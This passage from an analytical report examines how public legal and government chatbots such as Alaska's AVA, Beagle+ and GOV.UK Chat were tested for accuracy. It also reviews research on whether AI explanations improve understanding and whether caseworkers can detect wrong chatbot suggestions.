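To check accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car. Staff put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was, and LawDroid then adjusted the system. Repeating this after every change took too long, so the team cut the list to 15 questions, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, or to 16, according to NBC News. The shorter list included questions that AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and some basic ones that people were likely to ask often.

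A list like that is a sensible way to check that an update hasn't brought back an old mistake, but a poor way to estimate how often AVA is wrong. If the 15 questions were a random sample of what users ask and AVA got them all right, its true error rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). A perfect score on 91 questions would lower that limit to about 3%. The real list wasn't random, and its hard questions make a perfect score more impressive than this calculation suggests, but 15 questions can't cover much of even a narrow subject.

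Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, told NBC News that the chatbot needed to be "100% accurate" because people would act on what it told them and could harm a family or an estate. She also said the team had given up on reproducing what the human helpers do, because the chatbot's answers were still sometimes inaccurate or incomplete. The model was cheap, at about 11 cents for 20 questions under one set-up. Paying people who know probate to read the answers was the expensive part, and they have to do it again whenever a model changes. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) advises courts to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for the content and the checking, and 30% of another's for the technical side.

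AVA opened to the public in January 2026. According to the Alaska Court System's question-and-answer page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it can describe procedures and identify useful forms but can't tell people what to do in their case or check a form they have filled in. Each answer links to the court pages behind it, which the court asks people to read. The court keeps transcripts and may let outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report. The page has no figures on how many people have used AVA, and no audit report seems to have appeared so far.

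The team found the chatbot's reference to a nonexistent law school before any grieving relative saw it. Compared with what happened in New York, that makes the delay look more like the project's main achievement than the failure described in press coverage.

### Beagle+ and its 99%

People's Law School, a charity that teaches the public about the law in British Columbia, relaunched its chatbot Beagle in February 2024 as Beagle+, which uses a language model to answer from the charity's websites. The charity has published its test questions, the answers and the marks, so outsiders can see much more of how it judged the chatbot than they can for the other three.

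People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes a test using 42 questions from real people. The charity chose difficult questions and deliberately included some that its websites didn't answer, which show what the model does when the search finds nothing useful. Eight were on matters the websites didn't address, and nine were on subjects the websites covered without answering the particular question. Another five required up-to-date knowledge of the law.

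Three lawyers compared the answers with an ideal response to each question and gave two marks. An answer was safe if it was legally accurate on anything that could affect a person's rights or next steps, so a slightly wrong name for an agency didn't count against it. An answer was valuable if its tone, language and content would help the person do something about the problem. The lawyers marked seven versions of the chatbot between September and November 2023. Five of them show the pattern:

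| Version of Beagle+ | Safe | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 1 | 25 |

In the third of these versions, almost every answer was legally safe, but the lawyers rated only one of the 42 very valuable. That number rose to ten when the team told the model to link to its sources within the answer and write at the reading level of a 13-year-old, and to 25 with a newer model. So a chatbot can be right about the law without being much use to the person asking. The final version still gave one bad answer, which received the worst rating, "very unsafe".

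Accounts of Beagle+ usually quote a different figure. Runyon reports a "99% accuracy rate in legal conversations". Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar with the developers, reports that accuracy rose from 70% with GPT-3.5 to 90% with GPT-4, and then to 99% after the team improved the search, filtered the responses and added legal oversight.

The 99% can't come from the 42 questions, because one failure would give 97.6% and none would give 100%. The earlier figures don't match either, since the lawyers rated 83% of the GPT-3.5 answers safe, not 70%. Runyon's wording suggests that somebody reviewed whole conversations, perhaps real ones, but neither source reports how many there were, how the team chose them or what counted as an error. If the reviewers used the charity's own definition of safe, 99% means that about one conversation in a hundred contained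 a mistake that could affect somebody's rights. That would be a very good result, and more reliable than many of the informal helpers people turn to. It would not mean that 99% of the answers were complete, or that users followed them.

Cyberjustice Laboratory also reports that Beagle+ had served more than 6,000 people for under $200 a month, and that 79% of survey respondents found it helpful. The laboratory doesn't give the number of respondents.

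In early tests, Beagle+ wrongly said that private car sales are always final, a common belief in British Columbia. A buyer asking about a faulty car may well already believe this, and would have had no reason to check an answer that seemed to confirm it.

### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

GOV.UK Chat has by far the widest scope of the four. It answers from tens of thousands of pages of guidance on topics from visas to childcare. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's website, built a prototype in July 2023 and then held two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app.

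*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) sets out the six criteria GDS used to judge the system. An answer should stick to the guidance the search found (groundedness). It should address the question, and the system should correctly handle questions outside its scope (relevance and answer rate). The answer should get its facts right (factual accuracy) and include all the necessary ones (factual completeness). The system should also perform consistently (reliability) and avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content that could damage the government's reputation (reputational safety). Another language model marks many of the answers, and experts from GDS and other departments check samples.

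*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. This measure is stricter than Vals AI's, which gives credit for each criterion an answer meets, and stricter than the Beagle+ test, in which lawyers forgave small slips. GOV.UK Chat's 90% and Beagle+'s 99% are therefore a poor basis for ranking the two chatbots.

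The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they worded their questions, so GDS made the chatbot ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, then of every 100 suitable questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none. People who get no answer can still ring a helpline, but those who get an inaccurate or incomplete one may not know that they need to.

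GDS also reports that 73% of app users surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey of the app pilot had only 45 responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people. The true share who found it useful could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%, even if the respondents were typical of the 641 people who had access. GDS had reported nearly 70% for its 2023 prototype, so there is no good evidence that users found the later version more useful, although it was more accurate.

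Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. The safeguards blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate response.

### After the launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS also said the chatbot was performing as well as it had in the recent pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so only about one in 70 had tried the chatbot.

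Later updates have given little detail. In July the Government Digital Service (GDS, 2026) wrote that "thousands of people" were using GOV.UK Chat. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) still called it experimental and contained no new accuracy figures. It also reported that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government. GDS treats this as a reason to be careful about expectations, which is sensible because people who are pleasantly surprised may also check the chatbot's answers less.

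Ministers have been less careful. The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), promises "clear, reliable answers instantly" and lists questions people can ask, including "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" The second half of that question is about the person's own case, but GDS designed the chatbot not to give advice. The press release also cites research suggesting the chatbot could answer up to half of the questions people ring government helplines about, but the government hasn't yet shown that people who use it make fewer calls.

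The most useful outside check, though a small one, came from LITRG, the tax charity whose question about the winter fuel payment produced a misleading "No". In May 2026 it asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions, and some of the answers were good. When LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct threshold, £10,000 of savings income, and added that other circumstances could still require a return. It also explained how the tax authority collects the tax from people who don't file one.

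LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot wrongly said it would not. British tax law generally treats such a gift as if the owner had sold the house at its market value. Someone who bought a rental flat for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 has a gain of £100,000 to account for, but no money from a sale to pay the tax. Most people would expect the chatbot's answer, because a gift doesn't feel like a profit. As with the car sales in British Columbia, the chatbot made the same mistake as many users would, and a user who sees nothing odd in an answer is unlikely to open the link below it.

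LITRG's impression was that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it points out that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both could be right, because accuracy can average 90% across all topics and still be much lower on one of them. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most. Accuracy figures for each topic would help users more than the overall figure.

### What the tests left out

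| Chatbot | Subject | Test of the answers | Reported accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity | City rules for businesses | Journalists' questions after launch | None | Removed by February 2026 |
| AVA | Probate in Alaska | 91 questions, later 15 or 16 | None | Public since January 2026 |
| Beagle+ | Everyday law in British Columbia | 42 questions, marked by three lawyers | 99%, basis unclear | Public since February 2024 |
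| GOV.UK Chat | British government guidance | Two pilots with 26,508 questions | 90% | In the app since March 2026 |

The weak models of 2023 probably don't fully explain New York's failure. Beagle+ opened only four months after MyCity, and its lawyers had by then judged 41 of its 42 answers to difficult questions safe. The two sets of questions were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, People's Law School had written down what a good answer looked like before it opened Beagle+ to the public, and someone who had done that for New York's landlords would surely have included vouchers.

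A narrow subject helps mainly because it makes this kind of checking affordable. It doesn't prevent errors by itself, as the law school invented by Alaska's chatbot shows. GOV.UK Chat covers far more than MyCity did, and GDS compensated by spending two and a half years on development and testing it with thousands of questions before the full launch. Few courts or charities could afford to do the same.

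Some organisations wait longer before letting the public use their chatbots. Lone Star Legal Aid, which gives free legal help in Texas, has built three. Two went into use in spring 2026: Juris, a research assistant for its lawyers, and LSLAsks, a guide to internal policies. The third, NAVI, is for the public and had not opened by September, when *From Pilot to Practice* (Ayala, 2026) described the project's progress. The paper gives no results for any of them. Lawyers who use Juris can recognise many of its mistakes, but most of NAVI's future users won't be able to do the same.

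All these evaluations examined the answers, the speed of the system or how satisfied people were. GDS's six criteria, for example, all describe the answers or the system. None of the evaluations published a measure of what users understood afterwards, or followed people to see whether they claimed the benefit, filed the right form or won the dispute. The "valuable" mark for Beagle+ comes closest, but it records only whether lawyers thought an answer would help someone take a next step.

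GDS did collect material that could have shown more. It asked 15 people to keep a diary of their use for a week and recorded 30 hours of interviews and observations. Participants said the answers helped them decide what to do next, and some said the chatbot had saved them a phone call. These reports are encouraging, but a person given a wrong answer about capital gains tax would have said the same. GDS also gave 99 people five timed tasks each, but its account of the pilots doesn't include how many people reached the right result, or whether people who searched the ordinary website did any worse.

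## Do people understand more after an AI explanation?

Researchers have tested what people understand after an AI explanation, but mostly with short texts, schoolwork or general topics rather than people's own legal problems. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. For example, a tenant who has an AI assistant explain a lease may answer questions about it correctly while the explanation is on the screen, forget most of it within a week, and feel well informed the whole time.

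### With the explanation at hand

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, is the largest experiment on AI-simplified text. It gave 4,563 people short passages on one of six subjects, in which they had no background. Five of the 31 passages were legal texts on matters such as housing and contracts. The study randomly assigned people to read the original, a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both. Gemini was asked to make the wording easier without dropping any content. Each passage came with two multiple-choice questions.

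People who read the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and people who read the simplified versions answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. Guessing would give 20%. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles but only 3.5 points for legal texts, where it amounts to about one more correct answer in every 29 questions.

Even that small legal gain is uncertain. The study describes it as significant, but only about 270 people took part in the direct comparison of original and simplified legal texts. The biomedical result, which comes from a similar number of people and questions, has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the margin for law is as wide, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 10 points.

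Participants who couldn't look back at the passage while answering the questions scored up to about 9 points lower, whichever version they had read. Simplification still raised their scores by about 4 points. That is encouraging, but the questions came straight after the reading, and a tenant usually needs to remember a deposit clause when the lease ends.

Two of the researchers' pilot studies show how hard it is to measure understanding. Long texts seemed to turn the task into a search for the right line, so the researchers shortened them, although real leases are long. They also asked participants to answer in their own words, but many wrote too little to mark. The final experiment therefore didn't test whether people could restate the reason for a rule, which is the most direct test of a working understanding. The participants were also paid survey-takers with no stake in the texts, and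 someone worried about losing a home would presumably read more carefully.

Rewriting a passage is only a small part of what an assistant can do. In the insurance experiment described earlier, people often made mistakes when they applied a text to a particular loss, even with the text in front of them. An assistant can ask about the loss and explain which clause applies. Google's experiment didn't test that kind of conversation, so its small gain may understate how much a good assistant could help.

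In *Translating Legalese* (2024), Ash, Kesari and colleagues tested summaries of US Supreme Court opinions. In July 2023, they asked 120 people, half of them without a college degree, to read about five cases each from a pool of 15. For each case, a participant saw either a short summary by legal professionals from the website Justia or one that GPT-4 wrote for the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old.

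Nearly everyone could name the area of law, whichever summary they read. The harder question was which way the court had ruled, such as for or against abortion rights. About 80% of answers were right after a GPT-4 summary, which Ash and colleagues call an 11% increase over the Justia summaries. They probably mean 11 percentage points, up from about 69%, since the overall average was 74%. The question had only two options, so many of the right answers must have been guesses. If everyone who didn't know guessed at random, the share who knew rose from about 38% to about 60%.

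The improvement is in a basic skill, though, because a person can know who won a case without knowing why. The experiment also compared an easy summary with a difficult one, and nobody read the court's opinion itself. A lawyer who wrote for 13-year-olds might have done as well as GPT-4, but GPT-4 offers a cheap way to write such summaries for thousands of rulings that no lawyer will ever summarise for the public.

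People without a college education were especially likely to find the GPT-4 summaries clearer and to want to share them with a friend. Ash and colleagues conclude that the summaries are particularly useful in helping this group grasp the content, but they compared education groups on how people rated the summaries, not on whether people knew how the court had ruled.

The researchers told GPT-4 to write in a way that would persuade the reader to agree with the court's logic and conclusion, because earlier drafts had added counterarguments and commentary that weren't in the opinion. That instruction makes sense for reporting what a court decided, but it would be a bad idea for explaining a letter about benefits. Someone who asks why their benefit has stopped needs to see where the agency's reasoning might be wrong. A clear and persuasive account of the agency's reasons could help that person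 understand the decision while making them less likely to contest it.

### What people know afterwards

People who don't ask an AI assistant often search the web instead. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared the two in seven experiments with 10,462 people. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In another, 1,979 people received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. A third compared Google's ordinary search results with its AI Overview.

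People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter advice that was more like everyone else's. Other participants were less likely to adopt it. Adding live links to the AI's answers didn't solve the problem. In an essay for ScienceAlert, Melumad explains that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to look at the original sources. This is a bad sign for official chatbots that count on users to open the links under an answer.

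Melumad and Yun judged depth of knowledge by what people reported and by the advice they wrote, not by a test with right and wrong answers. Originality also matters much less in law than in gardening. If twenty tenants each tell a friend the deadline for answering an eviction claim, their advice should be much the same. The shorter advice is more concerning, because it may leave out an exception that applies to the friend.

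*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured people's knowledge more directly, by testing them without the assistant. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey took part. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, another had a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers.

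Pupils with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the textbook group in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm but produced no extra learning that the exam could detect.

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the ordinary version gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, and that pupils copied its mistakes. The tutoring version had the correct solutions from the teachers. The pupils who did worse in the exam may therefore have been harmed by wrong answers as well as by skipping the work.

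A study of Chinese schools suggests that skipping the work harms learning even when the AI's answers are mostly right. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one county over 30 months as they took up assistants such as DeepSeek and Doubao. Research it cites found that two leading Chinese models could already answer about 90% of school questions correctly early in that period. Starting to use AI raised pupils' homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but lowered their monthly exam scores by 20% within six months.

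Most of the losses occurred among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it. Users who spent as long on their homework as non-users lost little. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so they had to assume that, without AI, users' scores would have changed as non-users' scores did. That assumption could be wrong if pupils tend to turn to AI when they are already losing interest in school. The estimated fall is also very large for a change in study habits, another reason for caution about its exact size.

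*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an American experiment that found the opposite effect. In it, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI, and most of them used ChatGPT. In a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who'd had access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later, again without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Cheating was more common in the AI group and could explain up to about a third of the gain on the first test.

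These students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, whereas the Turkish pupils mostly asked for the answer. Contractor and Reyes also compared students who used AI to help them do the work with those who had it do the work for them. The second group wrote much better essays while they had AI, but that advantage had disappeared a week later. The first group seemed to retain more on the later knowledge test, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The students also chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

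AI access did little for the quarter of students with the lowest grades or admission-test scores, and nearly all the improvement came from the rest. Even the weaker students at a selective American college are probably better at studying than most adults. This result is therefore discouraging for anyone who hopes that assistants will give the most help to people who struggle with forms.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled their results with those of other randomised experiments, 13 in all, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The losses often came from experiments where AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from those where it acted as a coach. A tutor that drew on the course text raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations, and classroom practice with a chatbot under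 a teacher's guidance raised them by 0.21 to 0.26. So some tutoring designs have improved results, rather than only avoiding the loss seen in Turkey. In another experiment they cite, closer to everyday paperwork, people who had used AI to learn to write cover letters still did better a day later.

Some of the positive evidence is weak. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review, combined 12 trials of personalised AI learning aids and found a bigger average gain, 0.53 standard deviations. But the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find substantial harm.

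### How well people judge their own understanding

People can't reliably tell how much they have understood, which makes this question harder to study. In Google's experiment, simplified text made readers more confident in their answers and made the task feel easier. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and literature, which the researchers don't list among the subjects where scores improved. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

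The pupils in Turkey also misjudged their progress. Dolan reports that those with ordinary GPT-4 thought they had learned as much as their classmates, although they did worse in the exam. Those with the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better than their classmates, although they had done only as well. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar mismatch among undergraduates. Using ChatGPT increased their reported engagement, but they scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

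In other studies, people underestimated how much AI had helped them or reported learning less from it. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates who were allowed to use AI knew more than the others right after the session but rated their own knowledge no higher. People who learned about gardening or healthy living from AI summaries reported learning less than those who had searched the web. People may judge their learning sometimes by how easy a text was to read and sometimes by how much effort they put in, though this is only a guess. An AI summary is easy to read and takes little effort, so it could lead people to rate their learning either higher or lower.

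Predictions about AI can be even less accurate. Contractor and Reyes asked the students who had worked without AI how much it would have helped them. On average, they expected a gain of about 25 percentage points, roughly five times the real effect on the later test. Those who had used AI guessed about 4 points, close to the true figure. Using a tool may therefore make people more realistic about it, at least when a test then shows them what they don't know, but people who ask an assistant about a tax rule rarely take such a test.

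Researchers have often relied on people's own ratings of how well they understand online terms of service. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*, Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025) asked 499 Americans to rate how well they understood short statements of what such terms can contain. Volunteers, not AI, wrote the statements. Most participants said they understood them, but the researchers didn't test this. The paper also cites an earlier study in which some readers of annotated privacy policies believed they understood the whole policy when they knew only the annotated parts. An AI summary of a lease could easily have the same effect, because a reader can't see which clauses it has left out.

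### What carries over to legal problems

None of these studies tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a new legal problem. The experiments with legal passages and court opinions came closest, but their questions covered only the text people had just read. In a better test, an assistant would explain one lease to a group of tenants. A week later, without the assistant, the tenants would read a different lease and say how it differed from the first and whether the landlord's letter about it was correct. A second group would prepare with the official guidance, and a third with nothing, since many people have no help.

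Until someone does this, the school results are only indirect evidence. They are somewhat relevant to law because the losses probably came from letting a program do the thinking, which isn't specific to maths. In the Chinese data, exam scores fell most in the social sciences, especially politics and geography, which involve written material more than calculation.

But the Turkish exam would be a good comparison only for people who would otherwise have worked through the rules themselves. A pupil who copies an answer misses practice that would have taught them something, with a teacher and a textbook to help. A tenant who asks an assistant about a notice may have no such practice to lose, because they might otherwise have guessed, asked a friend or ignored the letter. Even if the tenant forgets the explanation within a week, they are no worse off than if they had never received it.

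How often the problem comes back also matters. Someone on food assistance has to report changes in income and renew the benefit, and a self-employed person has to file a tax return every year. These tasks are like homework because the same method will be useful again. A person who lets an assistant fill in each form may be no better at it after five years, and could be stuck if the assistant becomes unavailable or starts to charge. Spending a few extra minutes learning why a figure goes in a particular box could be worthwhile for them.

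In many American courts, a tenant who doesn't respond to an eviction claim in time can lose without a hearing. If the deadline is five days away, the tenant needs to know which form to file, where to file it and what to put in it. An assistant that gets this right helps far more than one that teaches the tenant about housing law but leaves the form unfinished. Melumad, whose experiments are among the main evidence that AI makes learning shallower, also thinks AI is fine for quick factual answers. It would be unreasonable to withhold a correct answer from someone about to lose their home so that they can learn by working it out.

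This is a strong reply to the worry about shallow learning, and it seems right for a single urgent step. But filing the form is often only the first step. At a hearing, a judge may ask when the tenant reported the broken heating, or the landlord may offer a settlement in the corridor. A tenant who only copied the defence from an assistant may not know that it depends on having told the landlord about the heating, and so may not bring the text messages that prove it. Some understanding therefore helps people act correctly even in a single case, but it only has to last until the case is over.

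AI explanations could harm other people even if every tenant gets the right answer. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar of how AI affects what a community knows. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge and facts about the particular case, and people add to the general knowledge when they make the effort to learn for themselves. AI improves decisions now, but it also replaces some of that effort, so the community may know less in the long run.

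For evictions, general knowledge includes, for example, that a landlord usually needs a court order to remove a tenant. People often learn this from a neighbour or relative who has faced eviction, and anyone who has never heard it may move out as soon as the landlord tells them to, without asking an assistant. The model doesn't show that this kind of knowledge is disappearing, and nobody seems to have measured whether it is. An assistant could also spread it by adding one sentence about the court order to its instructions for the form.

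## Can people tell when the assistant is wrong?

Public chatbots, such as those in New York and Alaska, usually come with an instruction to check their answers. This makes users the final check on the system, which works only if they at least suspect that an answer is wrong.

The closest tests of whether people can tell when an assistant is wrong involved trained caseworkers answering benefits questions and lay people solving puzzles. Other studies asked lay people how much they trust legal advice from AI, or examined how they report using it.

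### Complacency and bias

People who supervise machines, such as pilots and control-room staff, tend to check a system less once it has been right for a long time, especially when they have other work to do. This is called automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe it in terms of errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output.

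Relying on a chatbot's advice can lead to errors of omission, as when a pensioner never thinks about savings interest because the chatbot didn't mention it. It can also lead to errors of commission, as when someone gives a rental flat to their sister because the chatbot wrote that no tax would be due.

But a pilot has training and other instruments to check the autopilot against. Someone reading an answer about capital gains tax usually has only the official guidance, and may have asked the chatbot to avoid reading it. "Complacency" is often the wrong word for lay users, because it implies they have stopped making checks they were once able to make. Most people also ask about rules too rarely to learn how often the answers are right, so their trust may come from other uses, such as recipes and emails. The effect of competing demands applies more directly. People often ask about a benefit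 or an eviction while coping with the lost job or illness that caused the problem.

### 125 caseworkers and a simulated chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and they help people with a dozen or more benefit programmes but don't decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

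The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that state agencies often make. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only older or disabled clients can. At least two experts verified each answer.

A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with every question. The researchers collected answers from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, then picked the most helpful right answer to each question and, where they could, the most plausible wrong one. They varied the number of wrong suggestions between caseworkers to create ten levels of accuracy, from 53% to 100%. The results should therefore stay relevant as models improve.

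Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, where guessing would give 20% to 25%. Even the weakest chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) raised the average score to 57%. The middle group (80% to 93%) raised it to 73%, and the best (96% to 100%) raised it to 76%, a gain of 27 percentage points over working alone.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, though. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw it scored 18.5%, compared with 38% for those working alone. On the four easy questions among them, the score fell from 75% to about 30%. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, but their plotted averages give a fall of 60%, or 70% if one counts only the caseworkers who passed an attention check. On any of these figures, a wrong suggestion misled more than half of the people who would otherwise have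 known the answer.

Caseworkers did worst when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as with the medical travel costs. They got 33% of these questions right without a suggestion and 7% after a wrong one. The figures are rough because they come from only four questions, but most real questions about benefits depend on circumstances in this way.

Afterwards, the caseworkers estimated how many of the chatbot's suggestions had been right. Their average estimate was about 76%, and their estimates were almost unrelated to the chatbot's actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). More than half had used a nearly flawless chatbot, which left less variation to detect and may have lowered the correlation. But the 26 people whose chatbot was wrong on at least a quarter of the questions didn't reliably notice. Years of experience made little difference to how well people did.

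Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers partly because trained professionals can stop wrong answers from reaching clients, but the caseworkers in this experiment stopped few of them. The suggestions contained no quotations from the policy manual, which might have helped. Lay people would know even less about the rules, but they know their own circumstances better than any caseworker, so they might notice an answer that assumes the wrong age or the wrong state.

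### How accurate a chatbot has to be

These scores make it possible to work out how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps more than it harms. Let *p* be the share of its suggestions that are right. A person's average score with the chatbot is then

*p* × (score with right advice) + (1 − *p*) × (score with wrong advice).

The chatbot breaks even when this equals the person's score without help, which happens at

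*p* = (unaided score − score with wrong advice) ÷ (score with right advice − score with wrong advice).

For the 35 questions, this is (38 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. The percentage varies widely by level of difficulty.

| Questions | Wrong advice | No advice | Right advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 81% |
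| 11 medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% | 17% |

The overall figure is low because most of these questions were hard. The researchers fitted a straight line to caseworkers' total scores on all 45 questions. The line reaches the unaided score when the chatbot is about 48% accurate.

A chatbot has to be more accurate to help people who already know more. Correct advice adds little for someone who would have got the answer anyway, while wrong advice can still mislead them. The 81% threshold for easy questions is imprecise because it rests on four questions, and it rises to 86% among caseworkers who passed the attention check. Correct advice raised scores on the easy questions by only about ten points, and that gain may be due to chance. If correct advice added nothing, a chatbot would have to be perfect to break even, so the true threshold could be close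 to 100%.

Gosciak and colleagues also tested a real chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers. It got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% when they asked the same questions in open-ended form. That is close to the break-even point for easy questions, but chatbots make fewer mistakes on easy questions. About 30 of the experiment's 89 questions counted as easy, and only four of those came with a wrong suggestion, partly because the models had produced few wrong answers to choose from.

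On the hard questions, caseworkers working alone did no better than guessing, so they would have gained from any chatbot that was right more than 17% of the time. Many lay people probably know as little about benefit rules as caseworkers knew about these questions. If so, they could also gain from a fairly poor chatbot, which is a good argument for giving people access to assistants before they are perfect.

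But a multiple-choice test makes everyone answer, while in real life someone who doesn't know may call a helpline. A wrong answer from a chatbot can stop them from calling. Like Vals AI's scores, the calculation also leaves out how much harm each mistake does.

### Good advice that people don't use

As the chatbots got better, the caseworkers using them fell further behind. The weakest group of chatbots was right 63% of the time on average, and caseworkers using them scored 57%. The middle group was right 87% of the time and caseworkers scored 73%, while the best group was right 98% of the time and caseworkers scored 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off in caseworkers' scores the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on the medium and hard questions. On the hard ones, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored about 65%, when copying them would have given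 100%.

The researchers suspect a lack of trust, which may be part of it, but caseworkers don't seem to have become more suspicious of the better chatbots. Across all 45 questions, they answered correctly about 79% of the time after a correct suggestion and 18.5% of the time after an incorrect one. If those two rates stayed the same whatever the chatbot's quality, caseworkers would score about 56%, 71% and 77% with the three groups of chatbots, very close to their actual scores. Gosciak and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often people agreed with good and bad chatbots. People who had already accepted more suggestions were more likely to accept the next one.

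Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore seem to have the same cause here. The caseworkers couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, so each accepted suggestions at a fairly steady rate. At that rate, they would accept many errors from a poor chatbot and reject good answers from an excellent one.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that as chatbots improve, caseworkers will make more errors by not using correct suggestions than by following incorrect ones, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of questions like the 35 in the table. Out of every 100 questions, caseworkers would answer about 26 wrong despite a correct suggestion and about 4 wrong after an incorrect one. They would score about 70%, while someone who copied every suggestion would score 95%.

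Someone who knew the chatbot was this good should usually defer to it, much as Hardwig argued laypeople should defer to experts. But they would have to learn how good it was from somebody else's test, because people in the experiment couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one by using it. The test would also have to cover the kind of question they were asking.

Rejecting good advice can also hurt lay people. Someone who is eligible for SNAP but believes they aren't will miss out on money for food if they dismiss a chatbot's correct answer that they probably qualify.

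### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

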